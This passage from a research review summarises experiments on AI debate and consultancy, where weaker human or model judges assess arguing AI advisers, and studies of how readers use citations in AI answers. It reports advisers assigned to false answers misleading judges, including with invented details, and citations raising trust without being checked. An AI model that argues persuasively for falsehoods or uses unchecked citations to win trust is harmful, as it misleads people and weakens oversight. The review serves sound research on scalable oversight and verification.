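People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Explanations for both sides removed that harm, but people then did much worse on the claims that the model had judged correctly. The same kind of calculation as before shows that a single explanation leads to more correct answers overall only when the model is right more than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was well above that level on these claims, so the single explanation was better on average, even though it made the model's mistakes more harmful.

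Reading the passages worked about as well as reading both explanations when the model was wrong, and slightly better when it was right, though neither difference was significant. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, while reading a single explanation took one. Adding the explanation to the passages did not clearly help. Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is still the more reliable method, particularly when mistakes have serious consequences.

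People who saw both explanations mostly chose the more convincing one. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that the two sides agreed, because GPT-3.5 had failed to make a case for the wrong answer. A model that argues better would not give them this clue. Even GPT-3.5 could mislead people with an invented detail. For one false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, the supporting explanation ranked him third in career wins and the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth, but a reader without the passage had no way to tell which was right.

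### People and unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of experienced judges by having each person judge only one exchange. The experiments included 507 people and covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o.

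One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had banned them, which restricted an existing market. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. The adviser defending the false statement had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and its opponent could answer by citing Concorde.

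Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 who talked to a single adviser, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, leaving accuracy at 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than among the debate readers.

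These results support the COVID-19 findings, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be chance with so few people. Of the participants who began with the wrong general view of the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed, only 44% chose the right statement after the debate, up from 20%. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

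Combining several people's answers helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate in threes and took a majority vote, the groups went from 43% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Another study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In it, 369 people read a debate about who was guilty in a story and chose the side they thought had accused the right person, with a small bonus for a correct choice.

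### When the judge is another model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI models instead. The COVID-19 results were encouraging. After a debate, GPT-4o judged claims about as accurately as people did (69.8%). Its accuracy reached 78.5% when the researchers told it to play the part of one of the human judges and gave the debaters the same description of that judge.

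The later experiment had more mixed results. The table compares its human judges with AI judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
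| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so the correct adviser could help them little, while the wrong one could still mislead them. The small Gemma model did about as well as a coin toss after reading the arguments.

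The table also matters for the break-even calculation, because every model was more accurate before the debate than people were after it. On these questions, a person would have done better to accept any model's answer, even Gemma's, than to judge the debate.

Elasky and colleagues argue that assigning advisers fixed sides can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because a model may have to defend an answer it would never have given. In their version of debate, one model solves a problem, a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a judge that heard only from the first model, using programming and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check.

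The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models the researchers tried, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept a wrong solution, and made no difference in the other two. For it to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. One written criticism worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals, so an assistant could get most of the benefit by having a second model review its answer once. Most scientific questions are harder to check than a computer program, and the researchers don't claim that the result extends to them.

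### Resolving the disagreement instead

Debaters have to keep defending their side even after their opponent makes a decisive point. Jiang and colleagues tried letting them switch answers. Two models that had given different answers to a question looked for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed assumption or step in the reasoning. Over up to five turns, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose the final answer.

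The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions from graduate-level science and other fields, and kept only those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The table gives average accuracy across two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
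| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two models' answers at random. Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations tested, but most of its advantage came from one pair of models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, showing the judge the two models' separate arguments worked slightly better than having them collaborate. On average, accepting the answer of whichever model was generally stronger would have worked best, but a user would have to know which model that is.

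The judge contributed very little to the collaborative method. In the sessions the researchers analysed, the models nearly always agreed in the end, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If the correct model had switched to the other's wrong answer, the judge had almost no chance of noticing. The method also assumes that both models are honest, whereas debate is meant to help when one of them isn't.

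Jiang and colleagues warn that models may agree on a false answer and that people may then rely on it too much. They tested only AI judges, but a person who sees two systems agree could easily take that as confirmation. The risk is greater on a question that scientists have not settled, such as what pairs the electrons in cuprates, because a shared answer would leave out the dispute that the reader needs to know about.

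## What readers do with citations

The judges in the COVID-19 debates could not open the pages that the AI advisers cited. Users of most assistants can open cited pages but rarely do. Citations can still help people who never open them, if the assistant attaches them only to statements its sources support. Otherwise, they may make a wrong answer more convincing. Experiments have produced some evidence for both effects, and people seem to check much more when the evidence is right in front of them.

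### How often people open sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to its sources. People opened a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Also, many of the searches were presumably for simple facts that few people would check.

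Users of a specialised research tool open papers a little more often. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, the assistant that grew partly out of OpenScholar. Users followed a link to at least one paper from 5.5% of the reports that a model grader rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality, so they checked the reports that most needed it slightly less often. These figures leave out some checking, because clicking a citation first displays a supporting excerpt, and a user may stop there. Clicks on these excerpts rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth questions, so people may learn to use them.

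Even peer reviewers check citations selectively. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience, of whom 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations and 47.3% named mental effort. As an example of what can happen when nobody checks, the paper describes a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

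### Trust in answers with real and random citations

If people seldom open sources, the presence of a citation may affect them more than its content. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people in March 2024. Each person typed ten of their own questions into a website, read a GPT-4 answer of up to three sentences to each, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the person's group. The citations came from a Google search for the answer's text, but nearly half of the people who saw citations were instead shown links from other participants' questions.

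Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Compared with no citations, trust was 0.16 standard deviations higher with one and 0.19 higher with five. These are small effects, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be chance.

Ding and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points, and making them random took away 0.27. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points above no citations, a gap that could be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

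The researchers counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over it, which showed the link's address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. About 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one.

People who checked more also tended to give lower ratings. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because the researchers assigned the citations at random but let participants decide whether to check them. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it, and a vague answer might prompt both a check and a low rating. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to come before checking, since their theory treats monitoring as a sign of low trust. If checking reduced trust, one might also expect people who had found an irrelevant link to trust the next few answers less, but their ratings did not fall significantly.

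### Reliance on right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim and colleagues who tested medical retrieval) directly measured whether people end up with the right answer, which trust ratings don't show. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

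For each question, participants saw a prepared response from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the responses gave the right answer, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links to web pages, in every combination. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
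|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Even so, more than two thirds of people accepted a wrong answer that came with links to accurate pages.

The results also partly agree with those of Ding and colleagues. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Sources can therefore make people more confident on average while helping some of them reject the error.

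People were most accurate with sources alone when Theta was wrong, but an assistant that is usually right should probably give both sources and an explanation. If Theta were right in a share *r* of cases, people's expected accuracy would be 0.734*r* + 0.318(1 − *r*) with sources alone and 0.799*r* + 0.231(1 − *r*) with both. Giving both is better when *r* is above about 0.57. For an assistant that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate assistant as they did to Theta.

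Participants clicked a source in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of those who clicked gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% of those who had no sources. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer. They may not have found the relevant figure on the page they opened.

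Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with such a contradiction and 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose by accident in just three of the 12 questions, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways. A contradiction in a scientific answer would often be harder to notice.

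### Evidence in the same window

People checked far more in the fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Its 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each came with the system's certainty as a percentage and two passages of evidence, which participants could open in the same window with a click. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

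Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Of those who saw only the verdict and certainty, 83% opened everything, compared with 55–57% of those who also got a written explanation. Explanations seem to replace some checking. People in the Theta experiment also clicked slightly less when there was an explanation, though that difference was not quite significant.

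Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explanations did not significantly change this, perhaps because they referred to particular parts of the evidence, so participants could check the explanations against it. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. But participants could easily reject a doubtful verdict by choosing "do more research", while Theta's users had to commit to an answer. The lower acceptance of wrong verdicts may therefore be due as much to the available choices as to the evidence.

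Readers who open a passage may also misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the source anyway, and some gave more credit to passages with statistics. Such readers might easily trust a retracted paper with impressive numbers.

### Why the results differ

Readers most likely checked so often because the evidence was easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two short passages next to the claim, while Theta's users had to leave the page and search up to three websites. In the experiment with random citations, hovering over a citation showed only an address. However, no single experiment compared showing the same evidence as a link and as a passage, so other differences may have contributed.

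The task is one factor in whether readers check citations. Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether a verdict was fit to publish, which makes checking part of the job. People who type their own questions mostly want an answer. Still, a demanding task isn't enough. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a small study in which 12 students had to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, but even then they hovered over only about 22% and clicked about 12%. They were nevertheless satisfied with most of the chatbots' answers.

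Money probably explains little of the difference in how often people checked sources, since the Theta experiment and the fact-checking experiment both paid a flat fee. Being watched may matter more. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and these people clicked on sources 64% of the time. High stakes do not guarantee checking. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with medical questions in which people clicked on sources only about 7% of the time.

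Knowledge of the field could make readers more or less likely to check citations. A specialist can spot a suspicious claim and check only that one, or recognise a cited paper without opening it. A newcomer has more reason to check everything but may not understand the source. The three main experiments recruited paid participants through the same website and used general questions, so they provide little evidence about scientists reading answers in their own field.

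### The time needed to check 20 citations

Twenty citations are not unusual for an AI answer. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports averages from 6.5 citations per question for Qwen to 52 for Grok. Google's AI Overviews on medical questions list 8.5 sources on average when they cite any, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

The Theta experiment gives a rough lower limit for how long it takes to check a citation. People who clicked at least one source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, and those who didn't spent 1.1, so checking a simple fact took about a minute. At that rate, 20 citations would take about 20 minutes. Checking a research paper can take longer, because it is longer than a web page about Brazil's population and the relevant result may be in a table near the end. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to open a source, 2 minutes and 15 seconds to find the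 passage, and 30 seconds to compare it with the statement. With these invented figures, checking one citation takes 3 minutes and checking 20 takes an hour.

| What the reader gets | Time per citation | Time for 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the paper | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| A link to the exact passage | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| The passage quoted beside the statement | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |

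A 600-word answer takes two or three minutes to read, and checking it through ordinary links takes at least 20 times as long. Few people who asked a question to save time would check the answer.

A reader could instead check a few citations at random. If four of the 20 don't support their statements, the chance that three random checks all miss them is (16 × 15 × 14) / (20 × 19 × 18), or 49%. Nine minutes of checking would therefore find at least one bad citation about half the time. If only one citation is bad, the chance of finding it falls to 15%. Spot checks can expose an answer with many errors, but they will probably miss a single wrong dose in an otherwise careful answer. A reader who can't check everything should start with the statements that a decision depends on.

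### Making sources easier to check

Most systems put a number or link after each statement. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a research survey, found this style in 62% of studies and notes that quotes and highlighting also let users see exactly which words support a statement. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people suggested quoting the relevant excerpt to make checking less tiring. The study recommends menus that open within the answer rather than separate pop-up windows.

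A quotation could have prevented much of the harm from the opioid letter, because the letter's key sentence mentions hospitals. Quotations would not expose every error, though. A short excerpt from the blood-brain barrier paper that OpenScholar misread might not have mentioned how the capsules got into the brain. Warren and colleagues also warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive. At a minimum, the program should copy the excerpt from the stored document and link to its exact place there. Copying matters because a model can alter a quotation it writes out, and the link lets the reader see the surrounding text.

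The layout of citations can affect how people use them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI that cited web pages. The sources appeared in a list behind a button, in a card that opened on hover, at the end of the answer, or in a sidebar level with the sentences that cited them. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others for critical thinking and for combining sources. The layout had no significant effect on trust. A program scored the critical thinking. Everyone also had to cite at least four sources, so the benefit may be smaller for people who are only reading.

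Assistants could also mark the statements that no source supports, which would make citations informative even to people who never open them. Suppose an assistant makes 80 correct statements and 20 wrong ones. If it cites a source for all 100, a cited statement has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as any other. If it cites sources for 76 of the correct statements and six of the wrong ones, only 7% of the cited statements are wrong, compared with 78% of the 18 it marks as unsupported. Theta's sources accompanied right and wrong answers equally often, so the presence of a source did not indicate whether an answer was right. Even so, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources, which would be a good reason if unsupported statements were marked honestly.

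An automatic checker could mark the doubtful statements for readers. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) argues for this, noting that links in tools such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM give access to sources but don't show which statements are likely to be wrong. Suppose a checker flags five of the 20 citations, including three of the four bad ones. With quoted passages, the reader could check those five in two and a half minutes and would find the three errors.

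The fourth error might then be more dangerous than before, because a reader could assume that someone had checked any statement without a flag. Checkers may also miss more than a quarter of the errors. In the comparison by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o judged sentences unsupported only about half as often as people did. An interface could reduce this risk by labelling the other statements "not flagged" instead of "verified", and by showing their quoted passages too.
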